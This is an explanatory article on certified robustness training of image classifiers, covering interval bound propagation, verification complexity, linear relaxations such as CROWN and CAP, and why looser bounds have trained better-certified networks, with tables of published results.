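# Certified training of neural networks, from interval bound propagation to SABR and TAPS, and why it has not scaled

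## What does it mean to certify a classifier, and why train for it?

Certified training prepares a neural network, usually an image classifier, so that a program can later prove that no small change to a given image would alter the network's answer. It is part of research on adversarial robustness, which took shape in the early 2010s, when several groups found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate classifier misclassify it. The altered images are called adversarial examples, and people usually can't tell them from the originals.

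The first defences were heuristic, and many failed against attackers who adapted to them (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024, *CTBENCH*). Other researchers therefore turned to verification, which tries to prove that a trained network is robust, but the proofs took far too long for networks of useful size. In 2018, Mirman and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues independently proposed training networks so that they would be easy to verify. Most of today's leading methods build on their work.

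### What the attacker may change

A colour picture reaches the network as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual assumption is that an attacker may move every one of these numbers independently, by at most a fixed amount ε, the perturbation radius. With a radius of 2/255, a value of 120 may become anything between 118 and 122. With 8/255 it may become anything between 112 and 128, a shift of about 3% of the scale in either direction. The pictures within reach of a picture x form the set

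B(x) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j }.

Mathematicians call this cube-shaped set a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest component.

The cube is narrow but has many dimensions. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. At 2/255, even an attacker who can only change each number in whole steps of 1/255 has five choices for each, which gives about 10^2147 possible pictures. That is too many to test one at a time, so a certificate has to cover the whole cube in one argument.

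### The worst case, from below and from above

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a loss L, a number measuring how wrong the network's output is, small on average over the training pictures x and their labels y. Training for robustness puts the worst loss in the ball in place of the loss at the picture itself:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

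*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) credits this min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues in 2018. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, but the inner maximisation is hard because the loss has many local peaks inside the ball and no fast procedure is guaranteed to find the highest.

Attacking the network gives a lower bound on the maximum loss over the ball, because the loss at any point the attack finds cannot exceed that maximum. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the ball, steps in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Adversarial training minimises the lower bound found this way, but a low loss may mean either that the network is robust or that the attack was too weak.

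The approach from above uses the logit margins. A classifier gives each class a score, called its logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. For each incorrect class i, let the margin mᵢ(x′) be the logit of the correct class at x′ minus the logit of i. The prediction at x′ is correct exactly when every margin is positive. Certifying a picture therefore means proving that the minimum of each margin over the whole ball is positive.

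The same margins determine the training loss. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, equals log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), where the sum runs over the rival classes, so it rises whenever a margin falls. Even when we cannot find the minimum of each mᵢ over the ball, we can compute a lower bound on it. Replacing every mᵢ in the formula with its lower bound gives an upper bound on the inner maximum, the highest loss in the ball. We get the lower bounds from a relaxation, which is a larger, simpler set that contains everything the network can output on the ball, and on which the smallest margin is easy to compute. The relaxation that needs the least computation uses interval arithmetic, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit.

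Suppose a classifier has three classes, and its two margins on a picture are 2 and 3, for a loss of 0.17. An attack lowers the margins to 0.5 and 2.5, which raises the loss to 0.52. A relaxation guarantees only that the margins stay above −0.4 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 1.05 on the loss. The true worst-case loss therefore lies between 0.52 and 1.05. We still don't know whether the picture is robust, because the attack didn't make either margin negative but the relaxation doesn't rule out a negative margin. Part of the gap comes from the slack in the relaxed set, and part comes from minimizing each margin separately to compute the upper bound, even though the two minima may occur at different points in the ball.

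### Why exact answers are expensive

These networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which leaves a positive value unchanged (the active phase) and turns a negative one into zero (the inactive phase). As long as no neuron changes phase, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly find its smallest margin over a cube. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, by skipping most of these combinations in its search. Other dedicated tools at the time could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

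In the worst case there is probably no way to avoid the explosion. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. (Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists; a certificate is the answer "no".) They started from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses of the form "a or b or c", and translated any such list into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU computes a clause as

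1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)),

which equals 1 as soon as one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Subtracting a value from 1 gives its negation. A last node adds up the clauses, and its total reaches the number of clauses only if all of them hold. Whoever can decide quickly whether any input brings the output to that total can also decide 3-SAT quickly.

The original proof had an error. A network's inputs can be any real numbers, so Katz and colleagues added a component meant to admit only values close to 0 or 1. As first printed, it also admits 0.5, and at x = 0.5 the contradictory clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" both come out true. Katz and colleagues corrected the construction in a follow-up article. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired it differently and supplied a step missing from the other half of the argument, so the result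 stands. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time once the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of neurons whose phase is in doubt rather than from depth.

All this concerns the worst case. Particular networks may be much easier to verify, and certified training depends on that.

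### How verifiers divide the work

An incomplete verifier computes one relaxation and stops. If every margin has a positive lower bound, the image is certified. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the relaxation may simply be too loose. A complete verifier continues until it finds either a proof or a counterexample, nearly always using branch and bound.

For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and a margin equal to 1.5 minus their sum. The sum is |x|, so the margin never drops below 0.5. A relaxation that bounds each neuron separately between 0 and 1 ignores the input they share and allows a sum of 2. The lower bound on the margin is then −0.5, and the incomplete verifier fails. Branch and bound splits the problem by the phase of the first neuron. Where x ≥ 0, the second neuron is 0, so the sum is at most 1 and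 the bound rises to 0.5. Where x < 0, the same holds with the neurons exchanged. The bound is positive in both branches, which proves the property.

On a real network, the verifier bounds each branch with a fast relaxation, discards the branches it has settled and splits the rest again. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as a form of branch and bound too, since it splits a problem in two according to the phase of a ReLU. Only unstable neurons, those that change phase somewhere within the ball, need splitting, so Mao and colleagues use the share of unstable neurons as a direct measure of how hard a network is to verify. In practice, every complete verifier runs under a time limit, and an image still undecided at the limit counts as uncertified.

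### Networks that resist attack but yield no proof

This gives three measures of accuracy on a set of test images. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack within ε. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network's answer is correct under every change within ε. On the same images, certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between them, but it is usually infeasible to compute.

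For adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack can be much higher than certified accuracy. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained networks against PGD and tested them with AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. He then ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images of each dataset, for up to 600 seconds per image. He ran the same tests on networks trained for certification. All figures are percentages.

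| Images and radius | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under AutoAttack, adversarial training | Certified (first 500), adversarial training | Certified (first 500), certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

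At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network withstands AutoAttack on 73.26% of images, while the verifier could certify only 6 images out of 500. The result leaves open whether the other images are robust, and many of them may well be. Mao and colleagues found the same gap with a different verifier. Their PGD-trained network kept 72.41% of its answers under attack, and none of the first ten images received a certificate within 1,000 seconds. Ten images is a very small sample, but if the true rate were near the 1.2% in the first result, ten images would usually yield no certificates.

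TinyImageNet is the exception, with 17.4% certified after adversarial training alone. De Palma penalized large weights five to ten times more heavily in that network than in the other three, which may have made it easier to verify. The first 500 images also seem easier than the rest. For the method in the last column, certified accuracy averages 27.61% over the full TinyImageNet test set, compared with 32.6% on these 500.

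Certified training closes most of the gap on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the verifier proved robustness on 322 of the same 500 images for a network of the same architecture, but standard accuracy fell from 88.23% to 81.55%. Unstable neurons account for at least some of the change in verifiability. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found that a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons at a radius of 0.1 as one trained by EDAC, a refinement of PGD training.

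Certified training originally minimised an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Researchers call such a loss sound because it never falls below the true worst case. Many newer methods mix in the result of an attack, which makes the loss unsound, meaning that it may fall below the true worst case. The certificates remain valid because a verifier issues them after training, without using the training loss.

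### The test beds

Nearly all results in this field come from a handful of image collections.

| Collection | Image size | Classes | Numbers per image | Usual radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 784 | 0.1 and 0.3 of the scale |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 3,072 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 12,288 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet64 | 64 × 64, colour | 1,000 | 12,288 | 1/255 |
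| ImageNet | usually 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | 150,528 | none standard in this line |

The radii on MNIST are much larger because its digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible after a moderate shift in grey level. ImageNet64 has the same thousand classes and 1.28 million training pictures as ImageNet, but each picture has less than a tenth of the pixels, so a result on one is weak evidence about the other.

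The network is also nearly always CNN7, which has seven layers, convolutional at first and fully connected at the end. Every layer but the last is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the values, and then by ReLUs. Mao and colleagues report that it has over 10 million parameters. They used it because earlier work had found it better than the alternatives in every setting, though for TinyImageNet they made the last convolution coarser to save computation. De Palma changed it only for ImageNet64, widening the second-to-last layer from 512 to 1,024 units so that it would have more units than there are classes.

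## How does interval bound propagation train a network that can be certified?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, until it yields a lower limit on each margin. Training then raises the limits on the margins. Two groups built on this idea in 2018. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, adapted abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. Their system, DiffAI, offers several ways to describe the set, some faster to compute and others more precise. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used only intervals and focused on the loss and the training schedule. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in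 *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, credit DiffAI with the first certifiably robust network trained on interval bounds, and Gowal and colleagues with making the approach more effective.

### Passing a box through the layers

At the input, each pixel value lies in an interval with the original value as its centre and ε as its half-width. IBP keeps a list of centres μ and a list of half-widths r for every layer. A fully connected or convolutional layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a bias b, and it transforms the intervals as follows:

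μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The centre passes through the layer like any other input. The half-widths add without cancelling because, in the worst case, every input sits at the end of its interval that moves the output furthest. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both limits. The same works for other rising activations, such as the sigmoid.

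For a single layer, these limits are as narrow as possible if the layer's inputs can vary independently over their intervals. The inputs to later layers usually can't, because they all depend on the same pixels. IBP ignores this dependence, so its intervals become too wide.

IBP uses two matrix products per layer, which take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. When Gowal and colleagues timed a small network on MNIST, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps. It took two minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues, which computes tighter bounds from the dual of a linear programme.

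### A robust point that IBP can't certify

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, centred at (1, 0), and let ε be 0.5. Then x₁ ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5. The network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and its margin is h₁ + h₂ − 0.8.

| Quantity | True range | IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| h₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Margin | 0.2 to 2.2 | −0.8 to 3.2 |

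Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are nonnegative throughout this box, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Adding h₁ and h₂ cancels x₂ and gives 2x₁. Since x₁ is at least 0.5, the margin is at least 0.2 and the point is robust.

IBP finds the correct range for each hidden neuron, but adding those ranges gives too wide an interval for the margin. The lower limit, 0 + 0 − 0.8, requires both neurons to be zero at once, but h₁ is zero only when x₂ is −0.5 and h₂ only when x₂ is +0.5. The true margins span 2 units and the IBP interval spans 4. Later researchers call the ratio of these widths, here 0.5, the propagation tightness.

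The slack in this example comes from not tracking the shared x₂, and any relaxation that does track it would give the exact answer. Unstable ReLUs play no part, because no neuron changes phase.

### From the bounds to a loss

As with any relaxation, the lower bounds on the margins then replace the margins themselves in the cross-entropy loss. Every step in computing the bounds is a sum, a product, an absolute value or a maximum, so the usual gradient methods can train the weights on this loss.

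Gowal and colleagues tightened the bound by merging the last layer with the subtraction that defines the margin. Suppose the margin in the example comes from a correct-class logit of 2h₁ + h₂ and a rival logit of h₁ + 0.8. Bounding the logits separately gives at least 0 for the correct class and at most 2.8 for the rival, so the margin is at least −2.8. Subtracting the formulas first gives h₁ + h₂ − 0.8, which is at least −0.8. The 2018 DiffAI paper did not include this step and used a different loss function. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, merging the last layer raised the certified accuracy of a small network by 3.88 points. Also replacing the softplus loss, which penalises each margin separately, with cross-entropy brought the total gain to 5.15 points. Larger networks gained less.

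The full loss mixes the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered picture with the certified one:

L = κ · L(ordinary) + (1 − κ) · L(certified)

In the example, the margin at the centre of the box is 1.2, so the ordinary loss is 0.26. The certified loss, at a margin of −0.8, is 1.17. With κ at one half, the mixture is 0.72, which here is above the true worst-case loss of 0.60. But only the certified loss is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case loss, so the mixture is not sound when κ is above zero.

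### Why a loose bound still works for training

A verifier has to take the network as it finds it, while training can change the weights until the bound is tight enough. To see how, give x₂ an adjustable weight a, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + a·x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − a·x₂). The example above has a = 1. For any a between 0 and 1, x₂ still cancels everywhere in the box and the true minimum stays at 0.2. The IBP limit does depend on a. Each hidden neuron now has a lower limit of 0.5 − 0.5a, which gives

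lower limit on the margin = 0.2 − a.

Gradient descent on the certified loss therefore reduces a. Once a falls below 0.2, IBP certifies the point, and at a = 0 its lower limit is exact. Adversarial training would not favor a smaller a, because the network's output, and so the margin an attack could find, is the same everywhere in the box for all these values of a.

The change does matter outside the box. At the input (0, 1), h₁ + h₂ equals a, so reducing a to zero removes the network's response to x₂ there. If classifying other training pictures depended on that response, the network would have to produce it another way or lose it. Gowal and colleagues saw something similar on real images. The first-layer filters of IBP-trained networks were extremely sparse compared with those of ordinary networks, and they concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, so larger networks are often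 preferable.

The bounds also tightened during training on a toy problem with 13 points in a square and a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Densely sampling the ball around one training point showed which outputs the network actually reached. The IBP box was much larger than this set at first, but fit it more closely as training went on.

### Raising ε and lowering κ gradually

Training at the full radius from the start fails. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, no network that Gowal and colleagues trained this way exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is the share of test digits that are ones. These networks had presumably learned to give the same answer for every image. A network with constant output is easy to certify because its output intervals have zero width. When the initial bounds are enormous, shrinking the output to a constant quickly lowers the certified loss.

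Gowal and colleagues avoided this by scheduling ε and κ. They started with ε at 0 and κ at 1, which is ordinary training, and after a short warm-up raised ε and lowered κ linearly. The intervals widen slowly enough for the weights to adjust, and the network can already classify the images by the time the certified loss starts to contribute to training. They considered the ε schedule necessary and used the κ schedule mainly to preserve standard accuracy. They tried final κ values of 0 and 0.5 and kept the better network.

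On CIFAR-10, training consisted of 5,000 steps on the ordinary loss, 50,000 steps of gradual change and 45,000 steps at the final values. The final training radius was 10% larger than the test radius. For MNIST at a test radius of 0.3, the network was trained at 0.4 because training at a larger radius improved generalisation.

### The networks of 2018

The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had five convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer, the same sequence as in CNN7. They certified images from both datasets with a complete verifier, allowing ten minutes per image, and used a linear relaxation when the verifier timed out. They also recorded how many images IBP could certify alone. The table gives accuracies in percent.

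| Images and radius | Standard | Under PGD | Certified, complete verifier | Certified, IBP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 | 97.89 | 97.77 | 97.08 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34 | 93.88 | 91.95 | 91.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16 | 54.91 | 50.02 | 44.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49 | 34.77 | 32.04 | 31.56 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 15.96 | 9.12 | not run | 6.13 |

The last two columns are the best evidence that training tightened the bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certifies nearly as many images as the complete verifier, and accuracy under PGD is only about three points higher. At 2/255 the gap between PGD and IBP alone is almost eleven points, so the bounds stayed looser there. Some of that gap may be images that aren't robust, because PGD can miss attacks. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each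 of ten random starts, but exhaustive search found a change that made the network classify it as a two.

These were large improvements at the time. The best earlier result on MNIST at 0.3 was 80.68%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wong and colleagues had certified 21.78%, and Dvijotham and colleagues 26.67% at a slightly smaller radius. At 2/255, IBP did not beat the 53.89% that Wong and colleagues had reached. According to a later paper by Zhang and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues cite, the 8/255 network had also received some PGD training, so its score may not be due to IBP alone.

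The ImageNet64 network was a Wide-ResNet with 8 million parameters, and a complete verifier was too slow to use on it. Its certified accuracy was 6.13%, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among a thousand classes, but its standard accuracy was only 15.96%, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training. Work following DiffAI also moved to bigger networks. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) trained networks as deep as ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 for certification, whereas the earliest methods had handled at most two convolutional layers.

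### Why the bounds explode at the start

The CIFAR-10 networks of 2018 needed 3,200 epochs (passes through the training data). Shi and colleagues traced these long schedules to two faults, the first of which concerns the random initial weights.

Consider a neuron with n inputs. The width of its interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. On average, that is n times the mean absolute weight times the mean input width. A ReLU halves the average width, because random weights are as likely to be negative as positive. From one layer to the next, the average width therefore grows by the factor

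gain = (n / 2) × mean of |w|.

Standard initialisations scale a neuron's weights in proportion to 1/√n, where n is its number of inputs. This suits ordinary signals, which have mixed signs and partly cancel when the neuron adds them up. Interval widths never cancel, so the gain, the factor by which a layer widens them, grows with √n. With PyTorch's default version of Xavier initialisation, the gain is √n/4. In the seven-layer network CNN7, this is 1.3 for the first convolution, where each neuron has 27 inputs, and 45 for the fully connected layer, where each has 32,768. Together, the six hidden layers widen an interval by a factor of more than 100,000 before training begins.

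Shi and colleagues fix this by drawing each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n. The mean absolute weight is then 2/n and the gain is exactly 1, whatever the size of the layer. This calculation leaves out batch normalisation, which can widen the intervals again. In a CNN7 with batch normalisation, the new weights still gave clearly tighter bounds in the first epoch, but most of the advantage was gone a few epochs later.

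### Dead neurons

The other fault is that training on IBP bounds favours inactive neurons. If the upper limit of a neuron's input is zero or less, the ReLU outputs zero for every image in the ball, so the interval after it has zero width, whereas an active neuron passes on the full width of its interval. A network with too many inactive neurons has little capacity left to tell classes apart.

Batch normalisation counteracts this by subtracting each neuron's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from unaltered images. This moves the intervals back towards zero, so fewer of them are entirely negative. Earlier networks for certified training used it in only some layers, but Shi and colleagues put it after every layer except the last. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the share of inactive neurons fell from 90.57% to 75.90% and that of active neurons rose from 7.37% to 21.30%. In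 both cases fewer than 3% of the neurons were unstable, so branch and bound had very few left to split.

Two further penalties address the same faults while ε is rising. The first applies when a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The second takes the ratio of the active neurons' contribution to the inactive neurons' contribution, once for the mean of the layer's interval centres and once for their variance, and applies when either ratio is below one half or above two. The weight of both penalties shrinks as ε grows and reaches zero at the full radius, so the last part of training uses only the certified loss.

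### What the repairs achieved

Shi and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at radius ε = 8/255 for 160 epochs, with one epoch at ε = 0, 80 with ε rising, and 79 at the full radius. They ran every combination five times and certified with IBP alone. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Training | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, no batch normalisation | 42.92 | 30.57 |
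| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 42.79 | 30.79 |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 46.20 | 32.99 |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 45.41 | 32.37 |
| The same, with the penalties but not the initialisation | 47.55 | 33.66 |
| All three changes | 48.28 | 34.42 |

Batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the total gain of 3.85 points. The new initialisation has the neatest theory, but it slightly lowered certified accuracy on its own and helped only when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialisation also reduces the variance of the network's outputs, which may harm the early epochs, when ε is small and training is close to standard training. The penalties seem to depend on batch normalisation. When Shi and colleagues removed it and kept everything else, certified accuracy was 30.09%, no better than plain IBP.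 Without normalisation, training can satisfy the penalty on interval width by making all the outputs small.

The best single run reached 34.97%, compared with 31.56% for the network of Gowal and colleagues under the same IBP-only test. Shi and colleagues needed about 2.6 hours of training on one graphics card, and they put the older 3,200-epoch schedule at 45 card-hours. The number of weight updates fell proportionally much less than the number of epochs, because Shi and colleagues updated the weights after every 128 pictures and Gowal and colleagues after every 1,600. The newer schedule's 160 epochs amount to about 62,500 updates, compared with 100,000 for the older one.

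On TinyImageNet at 1/255, CNN7 reached 17.64% certified accuracy in 80 epochs. The previous best was 15.86%, from a network trained for 800 epochs, though that network had higher standard accuracy (27.82% against 25.71%). Later tuning has raised plain IBP's scores further.

Shi and colleagues trained two more elaborate architectures, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt, but neither certified more images than CNN7 on CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet. Tighter bounds did not help on the short schedule. An accelerated version of CROWN-IBP, which mixes a tighter linear relaxation into the bounds while ε is rising, certified 30.33% of images on CIFAR-10 after 160 epochs, compared with 32.99% for plain IBP with the same batch normalisation. CROWN-IBP does better when trained for thousands of epochs.

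## Why did the loosest bounds train the best networks?

Wong and Kolter trained networks with a tighter bound than IBP's in 2018, the year of the first IBP papers. Tighter bounds have sometimes trained better networks at small radii, but at larger radii they have usually led to lower certified accuracy than plain intervals. This is surprising because a tighter bound penalises a network for fewer failures that can't happen. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) compared five relaxations to explain this result.

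### Linear bounds on a ReLU

The tighter methods bound each neuron by linear functions of the neurons before it, whereas IBP uses two constants. Only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be negative or positive, need an approximation, because the rest of the network is already linear. If the input v ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the ReLU's graph is a bent line, and the smallest convex set containing it is a triangle with the upper edge s·(v − l), where s = u/(u − l). The main relaxations differ as follows.

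| Relaxation | Lower bound on an unstable ReLU | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | u |
| hBox | 0 | u |
| CAP | s·v | s·(v − l) |
| CROWN | 0 if −l ≥ u, otherwise v | s·(v − l) |

CAP is Wong and Kolter's convex outer polytope method. It replaces every unstable ReLU with a triangle, which turns verification into a linear programme, and gets the bounds in the table from a quickly computed solution of the dual. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, is mathematically identical to DeepPoly. hBox, an option in DiffAI, treats unstable neurons as IBP does but keeps exact formulas for everything else.

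To bound a margin, these methods write it as a formula in terms of the neurons in the last hidden layer. They replace each neuron with its lower bound if its coefficient is positive and with its upper bound if it is negative, and repeat this layer by layer until only pixel values remain. They then set each pixel to the end of its range that gives the smaller margin.

On the two-neuron network that IBP couldn't certify, both neurons are stable, so a single substitution cancels x₂ and gives the true minimum of 0.2. If ε rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the inputs of both neurons range from −0.1 to 2.1, so both become unstable, and the true minimum falls to 0.1. CROWN still gives this exact value, and CAP gives 0.06. hBox falls back on intervals and gives −0.8, the same as IBP.

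The lines for a neuron depend on l and u, so CROWN has to carry out the whole substitution for every layer in turn, and the work grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) takes l and u from IBP and substitutes only once, from the output, so its work grows linearly with depth. In training, it blends the two bounds on the margin:

(1 − β) · IBP bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound.

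The usual schedule lowers β from 1 to 0 as ε rises, so training ends with pure IBP. Jovanović and colleagues also tested the linear bound alone by keeping β at 1.

### Tighter bounds, fewer certificates

Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. They plotted the share of images each relaxation could certify at different radii and computed the area under the curve. They then trained small convolutional networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same one. The last four columns give certified accuracy in percent, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

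| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| CAP | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP comes first in every column. CROWN-IBP beat it once, on a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, by 41.1% to 40.4%. Ten IBP runs on that network had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the 0.7-point difference is weak evidence that CROWN-IBP is better there.

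The order of tightness holds for ordinary networks but not for all. On the MNIST network trained with IBP, IBP certified 86.8% of the images, while CAP and CROWN each certified at most 46.7%. When CROWN uses v as its lower bound, it allows the neuron's output to be negative, which is impossible for a ReLU. IBP's bounds don't allow this, so neither method is tighter on every network.

hBox is different because it is provably at least as tight as IBP whatever the weights. The weights found by IBP training therefore certify at least 86.8% of the images under hBox too. Training on the hBox bound reached only 83.7%, so better weights existed and training missed them. With a perfect optimiser, a relaxation that is always tighter could never do worse.

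At small radii, the loosest bounds mostly lose their advantage. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a fully connected network reached 92.5% with CAP, 91.6% with CROWN and 89.5% with IBP. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) also note in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* that CAP tends to do best on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

Tight bounds can also help at large radii if training shifts to looser ones by the end. With β falling from 1 to 0, CROWN-IBP reached 30.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.0% for IBP and 24.3% with β fixed at 1. These networks trained for 3,200 epochs.

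### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the training loss. One is discontinuity, which the two-neuron network can illustrate. At ε = 0.5, the lowest input to each neuron is exactly zero, so hBox treats both neurons as stable and gives the exact limit of 0.2. Lowering both biases by 0.01 makes the neurons unstable. The true minimum falls only to 0.18, but the hBox limit drops to −0.8. The gradient describes only the slope on one side of this jump, so a small training step can cross it and make the loss much worse.

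CROWN's bounds jump where −l = u, because its lower bound switches between 0 and the neuron's input v. Take a neuron ReLU(x + w) with x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0 when w is close to 0. CROWN's lower limit is also 0 if w is slightly negative, but almost −1 if w is slightly positive. IBP and CAP have no jumps. CAP avoids one when a neuron becomes stable because its two lines approach the exact function.

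CAP suffers from the other property, sensitivity to small changes in the weights. Its slope u/(u − l) is a quotient of two numbers that both depend on the weights, and these quotients multiply from layer to layer. To quantify this, Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and wrote the output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. For IBP and hBox the degree is 1, so the bound changes in straight pieces. For CAP and CROWN it can be as high as

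2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹,

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of hidden layers minus one. With four hidden layers of 400 neurons, that is more than 10¹². This is an upper limit on the degree rather than a measurement, but a function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

The most controlled evidence concerns the jumps. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately worsened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU by up to ω. In one version the widening was constant. In others it jumped as the weights changed, and a setting F controlled the number of jumps while keeping the tightness about the same. Plain IBP averaged 86.1% certified accuracy on their MNIST network. With ω = 2, the constant version reached 73.4%. The version with the fewest jumps reached 78.3% because its intervals were somewhat tighter. Accuracy fell to 68.0% with F =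 100 and to 24.9% with F = 300. At ω = 0.01 the jumps were tiny and made no clear difference.

The two properties explain the order of the other relaxations less well. Each has at least one of the two faults, so the account would fit any ranking with IBP first. CROWN-IBP with β = 1 has both faults, yet it beat CAP, which has only one, on all four datasets in the table. Jovanović and colleagues point out that CROWN-IBP has a lower polynomial degree than CAP. They also built variants of the relaxations to remove one fault or the other, but the changes often harmed another property, and no variant beat IBP. The ranking also depends partly on the training settings. When they doubled the learning rate for a fully connected MNIST network, IBP fell from 74.0% to 61.1%, below the 70.3% that CROWN-IBP reached with β = 1.

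Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying how smoothly the loss changes during training. Every linear relaxation ends with an upper bound of the form

g · x + ε · Σ|gⱼ| + b,

where g contains one slope for each pixel value and depends on the weights. They derived a limit on how much the gradient of the loss can change from one training step to the next. Two of its terms depend on how g varies with the weights. For IBP g is always zero, so both terms vanish.

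They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of 8/255. At the start, CAP had the lowest loss (0.85), followed by CROWN-IBP with β = 1 (1.20) and IBP (1.64). By the end, IBP had the lowest test error (73.19%), followed by CAP (73.91%) and CROWN-IBP (75.82%). While the radius was rising, the losses of the two linear methods varied much more along the gradient direction than IBP's. CAP still finished less than a point behind IBP, so this variation didn't raise its test error much here.

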